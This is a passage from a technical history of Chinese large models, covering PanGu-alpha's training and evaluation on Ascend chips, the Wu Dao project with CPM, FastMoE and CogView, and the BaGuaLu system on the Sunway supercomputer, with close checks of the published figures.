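MindSpore's Auto-parallel module automates much of the work of splitting a model across chips. A programmer writes the model as if for one chip and adds a short note to each operation. With the note ((2, 1), (1, 2)) on a matrix multiplication, MindSpore cuts the input into two blocks of rows and the parameters into two blocks of columns, and four chips each receive a different pair of blocks. MindSpore also inserts the steps where chips must exchange partial results, and rearranges the data when two neighbouring operations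 use different cuts.

Engineers using the PanGu-alpha version of MindSpore still chose how to divide the work across processors themselves, so Peng Cheng Laboratory overstated that version's abilities when it called MindSpore the industry's first framework with fully automatic parallelism. Zeng and colleagues listed a program that would search for the best combination of divisions as future work.

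### The training run

The 200B model trained for 260,000 steps. It used 2,048 processors, half of Cloud Brain II, for the first 130,000 steps, then 1,024 for the rest because the team wanted the other chips for different experiments. Each copy of the model needed 128 chips, so the simplest way to shrink the run would have been to go from 16 copies to eight, but Zeng and colleagues do not describe how they did it or how long the run took. Cloud Brain II began trial operation in October 2020, so the team must have completed the preparatory work and trained all three models in less than seven months.

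Besides the training loss, the team measured perplexity on web pages set aside for the purpose. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A value of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 16 tokens.

| Model | Final training loss | Perplexity on held-out web pages |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6B | 2.64 | 19.33 |
| 13B | 2.58 | 17.69 |
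| 200B | 2.49 | 15.59 |

The models with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters were trained on the same text, so the gain between them is a fair measure of the effect of size. The further improvement from 17.69 to 15.59 at 207 billion parameters is harder to interpret, because the held-out pages came from Common Crawl and the largest model had trained on far more Common Crawl text than the others. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with web pages.

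The losses were still falling when training stopped, and Zeng and colleagues called their models under-trained.

### How many tokens the model read

The amount of text behind the 200B model is uncertain. The number of tokens equals steps × batch size × 1,024, the length of each sequence, but Zeng and colleagues do not give the batch size. VentureBeat put the total at 40 billion tokens. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 247*, a newsletter on AI research, likewise noted that the team had trained on far fewer tokens than OpenAI. On the 40-billion figure, an average step covered about 150 sequences, and the whole run took about a sixth of GPT-3's computation. (VentureBeat's figure for GPT-3, 499 billion tokens, is the size of its training collection. The run itself processed 300 billion.)

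The paper's table of data sources does not fit this figure or any other single total. For each source, it lists the tokens available, the share of the training mix, and the number of epochs, or passes through the source. Multiplying the tokens by the epochs and dividing by the share should give the total number of training tokens, whichever source is used. For web pages, the result is 176.2 billion × 0.85 ÷ 0.628, or about 238 billion tokens.

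| Source | Tokens available | Share of mix | Epochs | Implied total for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-books | 30.9 billion | 12.23% | 0.41 | 104 billion |
| Common Crawl | 176.2 billion | 62.81% | 0.85 | 238 billion |
| Encyclopedias | 5.8 billion | 6.9% | 3 | 252 billion |
| News | 19.8 billion | 7.83% | 2.2 | 556 billion |
| Public datasets | 25.8 billion | 10.23% | 3.65 | 920 billion |

These totals differ by a factor of nine. The shares of the e-books, news and public datasets are almost exactly proportional to their sizes, so training should have gone through all three equally often. But the table gives 0.41, 2.2 and 3.65 epochs, respectively. At least one column must be wrong or describe something else, such as a different stage of the project.

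The 40-billion figure is the best available, but it is weak. It agrees with Clark's reading of the paper and with the team's own description of the model as under-trained. Adding up tokens × epochs for all five sources would give 318 billion, slightly more than GPT-3 processed, which doesn't fit Clark's description of the total as far fewer. If 40 billion is right, the largest model was trained on less than a sixth of the roughly 250 billion tokens the team had collected and cleaned.

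### What the tests covered

Zeng and colleagues tested the 2.6B and 13B models on a range of Chinese language tasks. They evaluated the 200B model only by its perplexity and samples of its writing.

The tests followed GPT-3's method. In the zero-shot setting the prompt contains only the question, and in the few-shot setting a handful of solved examples come before it. The model's parameters do not change in either setting. For multiple-choice tasks, the researchers filled in each possible answer, measured the perplexity of the resulting text, and counted the answer with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice.

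The first comparison was with CPM, another Chinese model of 2.6 billion parameters, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. PanGu-alpha 2.6B did better on 11 of 16 tasks zero-shot and 12 with one example. The paper claims 14 for the few-shot setting, but its table shows 13, as do Gao's slides. PanGu-alpha's lead was clearest on tasks that required a written answer, while CPM was better at sorting news headlines by topic.

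The second comparison was between PanGu-alpha 2.6B and 13B. These are some of the few-shot scores, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Task | 2.6B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions on a passage (CMRC2018, overlap with the correct answer) | 23.22 | 29.23 |
| The same, another dataset (DRCD) | 18.29 | 23.46 |
| Factual questions with no passage (WebQA, overlap) | 33.81 | 41.21 |
| Choosing the missing idiom (CHID, accuracy) | 66.56 | 70.91 |
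| Working out what a pronoun refers to (CLUEWSC2020, accuracy) | 72.70 | 78.62 |
| Sorting news headlines by topic (TNEWS, accuracy) | 63.62 | 65.17 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another (CMNLI, accuracy) | 51.17 | 46.18 |
| The same, another dataset (OCNLI, accuracy) | 46.78 | 46.44 |

The larger model was better at nearly all tasks that required writing an answer, by an average of 3 points according to the team. It was worse on sentence inference, which Zeng and colleagues compared to a similar weakness in GPT-3. It also did worse at predicting a word from a long context, with a perplexity of 19.18 against the smaller model's 16.70, but they did not comment on this result.

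Small differences in these tables are not very reliable. On one sentence-completion task, the same 2.6B model scores 61.93 zero-shot in the comparison with CPM and 68.22 in the comparison with the 13B model. That gap is twice the 13B model's average advantage. Some test material may also have been in the training text, which included the public dataset DuReader, one of the reading tests. The team had removed the labels, but the models could still have seen the passages.

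Zeng and colleagues printed poems, couplets, summaries, dialogues and fiction generated by the 200B model, and reported that roughly 90% of the outputs in its best categories were acceptable to people. They did not say how many samples were judged or by whom. They admitted that the model's long answers to everyday questions contained irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences. One such answer, on how to train a cat, turns to bathing it and brushing its teeth.

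Outside observers often judged PanGu-alpha by its size. Ding and Xiao, for example, used parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance when they compared Chinese and Western models, including PanGu-alpha with its 207 billion parameters. The proxy works only if developers train a model on enough text, and PanGu-alpha's developers said that they had not.

### What the team released

Registered users could download the 2.6B and 13B models from OpenI, an open-source platform connected to Peng Cheng Laboratory. The project used the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The laboratory added versions for PyTorch, the framework that most researchers use with Nvidia GPUs, so people without Ascend chips could run the models.

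Peng Cheng Laboratory did not go on to release the 200B model. Its download page, which carries a notice about terms updated in January 2024, lists the model with "stay tuned" in place of a file. Other statements from the project contradict this. Gao's slides present PanGu-alpha's code, data and models, including the 200B model, as fully open. *Pengcheng-PanGu* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2022) called PanGu-alpha the world's first fully open-source Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters.

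The 200B model's size was part of the difficulty. Its files took up about a terabyte, and it needed 64 Ascend processors to generate text, compared with eight for the smaller models. The laboratory described testing it as slow and laborious and promised to publish the results when they were ready. No independent test is known, and outsiders, who did not have the files, could not easily have run one.

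### Evidence about the Ascend system

The run showed that Ascend 910s and MindSpore could hold a dense model larger than GPT-3 and keep reducing its loss over hundreds of thousands of steps. This was not obvious beforehand, because chips, compilers and communication software all have to work together at that scale, and MindSpore was less than two years old. The team also continued training after halving the number of processors, which showed that MindSpore could move a partly trained model to a smaller set of chips.

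There is almost no published evidence of how fast the training ran. Zeng and colleagues did not report the utilisation or the time per step, and neither can be calculated because the duration and a firm token count are also missing. They also left out the number of microbatches. With 16 pipeline stages, idle time as a share of ideal computing time is 15 divided by that number, which gives 94% for 16 microbatches and 23% for 64. In their 2022 paper, Zeng, Su and colleagues say that training could scale to 4,096 processors, but the abstract gives no efficiency figure.

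Other measurements of the chip do not fill the gap. In the June 2021 round of the industry speed test, 256 Ascends trained the language model BERT in 2.69 minutes. Gao compares this with 3.36 minutes for A100s, but the A100 result came from an earlier round, so the comparison favors the Ascend. BERT is also small enough to fit on one chip, so training it tests how well chips average their gradients but not the tensor and pipeline splits that PanGu-alpha depended on.

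Zeng and colleagues also mention no failures or restarts, though they very likely had some. In a job on 2,048 processors, a single failed chip or cable can stop all of them, and the team then has to restart from the last saved copy of the model. A laboratory choosing between Ascend and Nvidia hardware in 2021 could learn from the paper that a large run was possible on Ascend, but not how many chip-days it would take.

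### Later Pangu models

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) initialised Huawei's trillion-parameter model PanGu-Sigma with PanGu-alpha's parameters. By 2025 the company's Ascend runs were much longer and better documented. *Pangu Ultra* reports training the dense 135-billion-parameter model of the same name on 13.2 trillion tokens. That is about 330 times the 40 billion estimated for PanGu-alpha, for a model two thirds the size. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports a utilisation of 30.0% on about 6,000 Ascend processors, a measure that Zeng and colleagues did not report for PanGu-alpha.

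Huawei said in September 2025 that it would fully open-source its openPangu models, and the weights of at least one, openPangu 2.0 Flash, later became public. By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems, each with up to 384 of the newer Ascend 910C processors, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*.

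## 2020 to 2021: Wu Dao at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

PanGu-alpha was the largest Chinese model by parameter count for less than two months. On 1 June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.75 trillion parameters, and called it the largest model in the world. Researchers had trained it on the New Generation Sunway supercomputer. Wu Dao was also the name of the academy's whole large-model project, which trained many smaller models on Nvidia GPUs. These smaller models produced much of what newspapers praised in Wu Dao 2.0.

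### The academy and the start of the project

The science ministry and the Beijing city government set up the academy in November 2018, according to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020). Beijing Daily reports that the founders on the city's side were its science commission and Haidian District. The academy's members included Peking and Tsinghua universities, Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance, according to the news site Huanqiu. Huang Tiejun, the academy's principal during the Wu Dao project, later described the academy's task as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", according to Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025).

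The academy's leading programme planned to support 100 scientists each year until 2021 with more than 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) apiece, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). A full group of 100 would therefore have cost at least 50 million yuan (about $7.5 million) a year. By late 2021 the academy had 94 of these scientists working part-time and more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers.

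Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua and the academy's vice director for academics, led Wu Dao. In a transcript from the podcast Eye on AI, *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), he dates the official start to late September or early October 2020, about four months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. His team grew to more than 100 people and collected 1.5 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text, 1.4 terabytes of English text and two terabytes of images, for the total of 4.9 terabytes that the press later quoted.

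### CPM and CPM-2

The first result was CPM, a Chinese language model with 2.6 billion parameters that Tsinghua and the academy released in December 2020. *CPM* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives much the same reasons for building the model as the PanGu-alpha team gave a few months later.

The team trained CPM on 64 V100s for two weeks, using 100 gigabytes of text, mostly encyclopedias and web pages. Training took 20,000 steps, each processing 3,072 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 63 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, this required about 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/320 of the compute used to train GPT-3. That total implies that the GPUs ran at about 10% of their theoretical peak.

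Without any training on these tasks, CPM chose the right idiom from ten options 68.5% of the time and the right topic for a headline from four options 70.3% of the time. It was much weaker at judging whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 44.2%, compared with 37.4% for always answering "neutral". On a reading test, its answers scored only 13 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones, because it tended to write long, repetitive sentences.

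In June 2021 another group of Tsinghua and academy researchers released CPM-2, a Chinese and English model with 11 billion parameters, and a mixture-of-experts version with 198 billion parameters. They built the larger version inexpensively by training a dense model on Chinese text, continuing on a mixture of one part English to two parts Chinese, and then duplicating the trained model to create the experts (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, *CPM-2*, 2021). The published sizes imply about 32 experts per layer. The gate, which was not trained at this stage, assigned tokens to experts using a fixed random function that sent similar tokens to the same expert.

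The 198-billion-parameter version thus began as many copies of one 11-billion-parameter model. The CPM-2 team compared only the dense 11-billion-parameter model with mT5-XXL, Google's 13-billion-parameter multilingual model. After both models had trained further on each task, CPM-2 solved 69.4% of a set of school maths problems and mT5-XXL solved 61.6%. On a reading comprehension test, CPM-2 scored 86.1% and mT5-XXL scored 86.4%. The team also wanted to include the 200-billion-parameter PanGu-alpha model but could not get its parameters.

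### Wu Dao 1.0: four separate projects

The academy launched Wu Dao 1.0, a group of four projects, in March 2021. Xinhua Silk Road's *Beijing launches China's first super-large intelligent model system* (2021) called it "China's first super-large-scale intelligent model system". The table is based on Hecate He's *China's GPT-3?*, an article on the technology news site Synced.

| Project | Subject | Size | The academy's claim |
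|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Yuan | Language | 2.6 billion parameters | Comparable to GPT-3 on 20 Chinese tasks |
| Wen Lan | Images with text | 1 billion parameters, 50 million image-text pairs | 5% better than the winning team on a Chinese image-captioning test |
| Wen Hui | Reasoning, poetry, question answering | 11.3 billion parameters | Close to human level at writing poems |
| Wen Su | Proteins and genes | No parameter count given | Best results in its field |

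Wen Yuan was the CPM line under a new name. The largest model, Wen Hui, had about a fifteenth of GPT-3's parameters. Tang told the podcast that the team could not get access to OpenAI's interface, so the comparison with GPT-3 could not have come from its own side-by-side test.

The General Language Model (GLM), the method Tang wanted to use for everything, came from Wen Hui. The researchers remove random stretches of text and train the model to write them back one token at a time, using the text on both sides. GPT-3 uses only the words before a gap, while BERT, Google's model for understanding text, uses both sides but is poor at writing long passages. Tang wanted one model that could both understand and write text.

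The four projects were only loosely separated. Synced listed the training software FastMoE under the protein project Wen Su, while Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* put it under Wen Hui.

### FastMoE

Tang called FastMoE, software for training mixture-of-experts models, a cornerstone of Wu Dao 2.0. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a gate scores each expert for every token, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. For example, if a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token's scores are 0.1, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.25, the layer runs the second and fourth experts, multiplies their outputs by 0.6 and 0.25, and adds the results. Because the output depends on the scores, the backward pass also produces gradients for the gate, which gradually learns where to send each token.

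Google had trained the largest models of this kind, GShard with 600 billion parameters and Switch Transformer with 1.6 trillion. Its software depended on TPUs, Google's own accelerators, and on a programming framework that ran poorly on GPUs. The versions available for PyTorch ran only on a single GPU. He, Qiu and colleagues (2021) published *FastMoE* in March 2021, with open code, so that PyTorch users could train these models on multiple GPUs.

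FastMoE spreads the experts over many workers, each of which controls one GPU. A forward pass through one layer goes like this:

1. Each worker runs the gate on its own tokens and counts how many must go to each expert.
2. The workers exchange these counts, so that each can reserve enough memory. The counts change at every step because the text does.
3. The workers send the tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, in an all-to-all exchange.
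4. Each GPU sorts the arriving tokens by expert and runs each expert on its whole group at once.
5. The workers send the results back and restore the original order of the tokens.

Google's GShard placed one expert per layer on each TPU, while FastMoE can put several on one GPU. Each expert exists on only one worker, so the workers average only the gradients of the gate and the attention matrices. A team can therefore add GPUs and experts together without enlarging the all-reduce, although the all-to-all traffic grows.

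The academy advertised FastMoE as 47 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code, but that baseline was very slow. Jiaao He, the lead developer, explained in Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021) that the figure compares running an expert on a batch of tokens with processing the tokens one by one. A GPU is fast only when it multiplies large matrices, and He and his co-authors found that simple code reached less than 5% of a GPU's peak speed, so grouping the tokens was bound to bring a large gain. In the FastMoE paper they used a fairer baseline, an existing single-GPU PyTorch program by David Rau. FastMoE was consistently faster, by a margin that grew with the number of experts. Tang told the podcast that FastMoE was also much faster than Google's system, but the paper contains no such test.

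The paper also compares a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model that needed almost the same arithmetic. The team trained the mixture-of-experts model, which had 12 layers with 96 experts each and used two experts for each token, on eight GPUs. The dense model ran about three times as fast because FastMoE had to move tokens around. After 70 hours, though, the mixture-of-experts model had the lower training loss, so the extra parameters helped at this scale. In a separate speed test, going from two GPUs to eight raised throughput only 2.5 times, from 10 to 25 teraflops.

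FastMoE also lacked load balancing, a way to stop the gate from favouring a few experts. Without it, some GPUs can have too much work while others wait, and the neglected experts learn little. In July 2021, a month after the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, Tang said that his team was still working on this. The problem was familiar at the academy, where the CPM-2 team had used a separate method to balance its experts. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), a Microsoft paper on a rival system that came out seven months after the launch of Wu Dao 2.0, called FastMoE research software and noted that results from large-scale training were not yet available.

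### The 1.75-trillion-parameter run

Slides that Tang presented in 2021 give the model's shape and the length of its training:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 18 |
| Width | 4,096 |
| Width of the feed-forward part | 24,576 |
| Experts per layer | 480 |
| Training time on the Sunway machine | One week |
| Steps | 20,000 |
| Tokens per step | 20 million |

The feed-forward part of a layer is a pair of matrices that process each token separately, and in this model each expert is one such pair. One matrix expands a token's 4,096 numbers to 24,576 and the other shrinks them back, so an expert has 2 × 4,096 × 24,576, or about 201 million, parameters. For the whole model:

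18 layers × 480 experts × 2 × 4,096 × 24,576 ≈ 1.74 trillion

This is within 1% of the announced 1.75 trillion parameters. The attention matrices add about 1.2 billion, so the experts hold more than 99.9% of the total.

With a single expert in each layer, the same design would have 18 × (4 × 4,096² + 2 × 4,096 × 24,576), or about 4.8 billion, parameters. Tsinghua University's *GLM-130B* (2022), a post about a later dense model, reports that the team reached 1.75 trillion parameters by starting from a dense model of 4.8 billion and increasing the number of experts to 480. This match is good evidence that the configuration in the slides is right.

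If the gate picks one expert per layer, 4.8 billion is also the number of Wu Dao 2.0's parameters that act on each token, about 1/36 of GPT-3's total. If it picks two, as in the FastMoE tests, the number is about 8.5 billion, a twentieth of GPT-3's. Wu Dao 2.0 was ten times the size of GPT-3 only in stored parameters, and its run took about 4% as many operations as GPT-3's.

At 20 million tokens per step, the model processed 400 billion tokens in 20,000 steps, more than the 300 billion used to train GPT-3. A week allows about 30 seconds for each step. But the experts shared these tokens, and if the gate spread them evenly, each expert processed about 830 million, or 1/75 of what every parameter of the much smaller CPM had processed. How much the 480 experts specialized depends on how they were initialized. If the team copied a trained model 480 times, as the CPM-2 researchers had done on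 a smaller scale, each expert began with everything the 4.8-billion-parameter model had learned, and the copies had a week of training in which to diverge. If all the experts started from random values, each had very little text to learn from.

Tang said that the same group also ran a 100-trillion-parameter model in June 2021. The group only wanted to prove that the machine could run a model of that size, so it did not train the model to convergence, the point at which the loss stops improving.

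FastMoE's fast routines use CUDA, Nvidia's programming language, and cannot run on Sunway processors, so Tsinghua researchers and their partners developed a dedicated training system for the Sunway supercomputer, called BaGuaLu. The Sunway code remained closed. When the podcast's host asked whether all of Wu Dao's code was public, Tang said that a few parts were not, because the supercomputer code would be useless on an ordinary computer.

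### CogView and the models trained on GPUs

Tang told the podcast that only the largest model ran on Sunway and that the smaller ones, which he put at 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, ran on ordinary hardware. Asked how Wu Dao handled both text and images, he described CogView, a separate model with 4 billion parameters that generates images from Chinese descriptions. The team trained it on 512 V100s for about 400 hours.

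CogView treats a picture as a kind of text. A smaller network first converts a 256 × 256-pixel image into a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 tokens, each chosen from a codebook of 8,192 patterns. The main model then learns to predict sequences made of a caption followed by the image tokens. To draw a picture, it reads a caption and predicts the 1,024 image tokens one after another, and the smaller network turns them back into pixels. In *CogView*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected 30 million Chinese image-caption pairs for training. They found that the model also had to learn to predict the captions, because when they trained it only on the image tokens, it produced pictures unrelated to the text.

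The hardest part was keeping the training stable in 16-bit arithmetic. An ordinary model of this size failed within 1,000 steps because some values in its deep layers grew to between 10,000 and 100,000, large enough to overflow the 16-bit format. OpenAI had handled the same problem in its image model DALL-E by keeping some parameters and gradients in 32 bits, which takes more time and memory. The CogView team rearranged the arithmetic instead. The normalisation step in each layer gives the same result if all its inputs shrink by the same factor, so they first divided the inputs by the largest value. They computed attention scores at 1/32 of their size and subtracted the maximum before scaling them up again, which also leaves the result unchanged. They added a second normalisation to each block so that large values could not build up from layer to layer. The same methods stabilised an 8.3-billion-parameter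 version.

Each training batch contained 6,144 sequences of 1,088 tokens, and the run lasted 144,000 steps, for a total of about 960 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, CogView's training took about twice as many operations as the 1.75-trillion-parameter run. For the run to finish in 400 hours, each V100 must have sustained about 31 teraflops, a quarter of its peak, which is plausible for such a run.

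| Model | Parameters | Acting on each token | Hardware | Published test results | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | 2.6 billion | All | 64 V100s, two weeks | Yes | Yes |
| CogView | 4 billion | All | 512 V100s, about 400 hours | Yes | Yes |
| CPM-2 | 11 billion | All | Nvidia GPUs | Yes | Yes |
| CPM-2, mixture of experts | 198 billion | About 11 billion | Nvidia GPUs | No comparison with mT5 | Yes |
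| Wu Dao 2.0 | 1.75 trillion | About 4.8 billion | Sunway, one week | None known | No |

### The launch claims and the evidence for them

At the academy's conference, staff showed Wu Dao writing poems and essays, captioning images, drawing pictures and powering a "virtual idol". Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, a report for the news site PingWest, specified that the benchmark results came from "sub-models". One of these beat OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN at matching pictures with captions, and CogView beat DALL-E. Wu Dao held the size record only narrowly, since Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion parameters.

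Other outlets treated the separate models as one system. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described an AI "seemingly capable of doing everything GPT-3 can do, and more". The state newspaper Global Times called the new version huge, precise and efficient, and credited FastMoE with breaking through foreign technological bottlenecks. A Tsinghua article said that a 198-billion-parameter model needed only 320 GPUs, while GPT-3 used 10,000. But that model is the mixture-of-experts version of CPM-2, which uses only about 11 billion of its parameters for each token and so needs far less computation per token than GPT-3.

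The evidence for the 1.75-trillion-parameter model is thin. The slides give its configuration, and the team's later post agrees with them. There is no known published benchmark score for it, or comparison with its 4.8-billion-parameter base to show whether the extra 1.7 trillion parameters improved anything. Tang confirmed that his team had not compared Wu Dao with GPT-3. He said that its images were clearly better than DALL-E's, but that result belongs to CogView. The result rests on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures, as a group, resemble real ones, and the claim of a large margin applies to pictures that the researchers blurred before measuring. Blurring hides the loss of fine detail that occurs when CogView compresses images into tokens.

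Outsiders could not test the model either. Tang said that the academy planned to offer public access later, but that running the largest model as a service was too expensive. In 16-bit form, 1.74 trillion parameters take up about 3.5 terabytes, so a user would need about 110 GPUs with 32 gigabytes each just to hold them. The academy's partners instead copied the model onto hard disks and took it to their own companies. More than 30 large companies had joined an association to build applications, but they had little reason to prefer the largest model to the smaller ones, which the academy offered for free.

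The team's statements were more cautious than the press coverage. In the July 2021 interview, Tang said that more parameters did not guarantee a better model, and Jiaao He said that the general ability of mixture-of-experts models was still unclear. A year later, the researchers wrote that such models perform worse than dense models of the same size. When they began planning GLM-130B in December 2021, they regarded training a dense model with more than 100 billion parameters as an entirely new challenge, even though they had already trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1.75 trillion.

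The run was still a real engineering result, since a Chinese team trained a model on 400 billion tokens in a week on a Chinese-designed supercomputer. But it did not settle whether China's supercomputers could produce a model as good as GPT-3, because the team chose a design with a huge number of parameters and a modest amount of computation. Tang did not think the Sunway machine made China independent. He told the podcast that an end to collaboration with the United States would at least delay Chinese research, "because we do not have powerful chips".

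### Afterwards

Wu Dao's people and methods outlasted its largest model. Tang and his colleagues had founded Zhipu AI as a Tsinghua spin-off in 2019. The company developed the GLM line into commercial products and had listed on the stock market by January 2026. In a talk that month, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang recalled that his laboratory had stopped its successful work on other topics in 2019 to concentrate on large models. He also warned that China's lead in open models was misleading and that the gap with the United States "might still be widening", because most American models were closed.

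The academy later released smaller open models. One was Aquila, a Chinese and English language model released in June 2023, according to The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China*. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department added the academy to the Entity List, according to the encyclopedia article *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*, nearly four years after it listed the Wuxi supercomputing centre.

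## 2021: BaGuaLu, a training system for the whole Sunway supercomputer

In 2021, a group centred on Tsinghua University wrote BaGuaLu to train mixture-of-experts models on the whole New Generation Sunway, where it replaced FastMoE. BaGuaLu is named after an alchemist's furnace in Chinese legend. Ma, He and colleagues (2022) described the system in *BAGUALU* and presented it on 5 April at PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming.

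The 25 authors came from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, and Alibaba's research arm, the DAMO Academy, which was training its own very large M6 models on Nvidia GPUs. They included Tang Jie, who led Wu Dao, and Jiaao He, the lead developer of FastMoE. Their paper became known for a model with 174 trillion parameters, which the team never trained. The paper is more useful as a record of how well a computer built for scientific simulation could train a large model.

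### The machine

China's National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology designed the SW26010-Pro, the machine's only type of processor. The chip has 390 cores and is made on a 14-nanometre process, while its predecessor in TaihuLight had 260 cores and was made on a 28-nanometre process, according to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*. The Next Platform and most outside analysts name SMIC as the manufacturer.

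The 390 cores form six core groups. Each group has one management core, which controls the program, and 64 compute cores in an 8 × 8 grid, which do nearly all the arithmetic. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* that each compute core has its own 256 kilobytes of fast memory. Each group also has 16 gigabytes of ordinary server memory, so each one-processor node has 96 gigabytes. Together, the six groups can read 307.2 gigabytes per second from this memory. Liu and colleagues called its capacity and speed relatively modest for such a powerful chip.

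Ma and colleagues give the processor's 32-bit peak as 14.03 teraflops, about the same as its 64-bit peak and a quarter of its 16-bit peak of 55.3 teraflops. A training program therefore has to use 16-bit numbers to gain any speed from lower precision.

Published descriptions disagree about the number of nodes. BaGuaLu ran on 96,000, which have 37.4 million cores. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* gives 102,400, and Liu and colleagues used 107,520. The teams may have had different parts of the machine available. The lowest figure fits an outside report by David Kahaner of the Asian Technology Information Program. According to DatacenterDynamics, he told a supercomputing conference in 2021 that the machine had a 64-bit peak of about 1.3 exaflops and sustained 1.05. At 13.8 teraflops each, 96,000 nodes would have a peak of 1.33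 exaflops.

In 16-bit arithmetic, 96,000 nodes have a peak speed of 5.3 exaflops, about ten times that of the 2,048 Ascends that trained PanGu-alpha. They have 9.2 petabytes of memory, 140 times as much as the Ascends. A mixture-of-experts model suits a machine with this much memory relative to its speed because extra experts take up memory but add almost no arithmetic per token.

### Getting data to the cores

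Scientific programs on the new Sunway, such as the flame simulation, usually run one process per core group. A process is a running copy of the program with its own share of memory. Each node has six core groups, so it runs six processes with 16 gigabytes each. BaGuaLu runs one process per node, which can use all 96 gigabytes.

This also simplifies all-to-all exchanges. Six processes per node would mean 576,000 processes instead of 96,000, and 36 times as many pairs that might have to exchange data.

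The drawback is that a core often needs data from the memory of another group. The groups share a ring-shaped connection inside the chip, and 384 compute cores sending small requests around it at the same time can clog it. Zheng Weimin, a Tsinghua computer scientist and co-author of the paper, explained the solution at a conference in Guiyang in May 2023, which 谢 and 张 (2023), in *软硬件协同优化助力大模型应用*, reported for the local newspaper. It has these steps:

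1. In each 8 × 8 grid, the eight cores on the diagonal act as collectors, one for each row.
2. The cores of a row pass their memory requests to their collector, using the direct links between cores.
3. The collector merges them into one larger request and sends it to main memory.
4. When the data arrives, the collector distributes it along the row.

A grid then sends eight requests around the ring instead of 64. The programmers also ordered the six groups' reads so that the groups did not all use the same memory at once. One group's memory supplies only 51.2 gigabytes per second, which six groups reading from it together would have to share.

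Ma and colleagues report that the diagonal method raised memory access speed from 0.24 to 240 gigabytes per second, or 78% of the theoretical maximum. At those speeds, accessing one expert of the size used in Wu Dao 2.0, about 400 megabytes in 16-bit form, would take 1.7 milliseconds instead of 1.7 seconds. Zheng credited the two memory techniques together with a gain of only 5.3 times, probably because he was measuring a larger part of the program or comparing with code that was already partly optimized.

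### Which traffic goes over the slow links

The network between nodes was a harder problem. Links between supernodes provide only 3/16 of the speed within one. A mixture-of-experts model needs both all-to-all exchanges of tokens and all-reduces of gradients, so performance depends on which traffic crosses between supernodes.

If every node held different experts, the tokens would have to travel across the whole machine. Only 255 of the other 95,999 nodes are in the same supernode, so an even spread would send 99.7% of a node's tokens over the slow links. BaGuaLu's scheme, MoDa, combines this expert parallelism with data parallelism. In its simplest form it works like this:

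1. The machine consists of 375 supernodes with 256 nodes each.
2. All the nodes in a supernode hold copies of the same experts, and different supernodes hold different experts.
3. During the forward pass, each node sends its tokens to the supernodes with the right experts and receives the results.
4. After the backward pass, the nodes of a supernode average the gradients of their shared experts over the fast links.

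The all-to-all exchange thus uses the slow links. Ma and colleagues chose this arrangement because the all-reduce moves 16 to 24 times as much data. The all-reduce is larger because a node must average the gradients of every parameter it holds, no matter how few tokens it has processed.

The upper figure is easy to reproduce with an expert of Wu Dao 2.0's size. Such an expert has about 201 million parameters, so its 16-bit gradients take up 403 megabytes, and a ring all-reduce sends nearly twice that, or 805 megabytes. A sequence of 1,024 tokens, each a vector of 4,096 numbers, takes up 8.4 megabytes. The tokens go to the expert and back in the forward pass, and their gradients make the same round trip in the backward pass, for a total of 34 megabytes. The all-reduce therefore sends about 24 times as much data as the token exchange.

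If the all-to-all takes one unit of time on the fast links and the all-reduce takes 16, each would take 5.3 times as long on the slow links. Communication then takes about 21 units in total with the all-to-all on the slow links, and about 86 with the all-reduce there instead. The gain for the whole training step is smaller because the nodes also spend time on arithmetic. Ma and colleagues measured 386 petaflops with MoDa and 235 with the alternative, a gain of 64%.

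Sections 4.2 and 4.3 of the paper give opposite accounts of which traffic stays inside a supernode. The version described here is more believable because the all-reduce is large, which is a reason to keep it on the fast links.

### Load balancing, updates and precision

BaGuaLu also had load balancing, which FastMoE lacked at its release. Its method, SWIPE, limits how many tokens each expert may take and moves the rest to experts below the limit. For example, if the gate assigns 6, 3, 2 and 1 tokens to four experts and the limit is three, SWIPE moves three tokens from the first expert, sending one to the third and two to the fourth.

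The nodes now have equal work, but three of the 12 tokens go to an expert other than the one the gate scored highest. This does little harm early in training, when the experts hardly differ. It could matter more once they have specialised, but the team's training run was too short to show whether it does.

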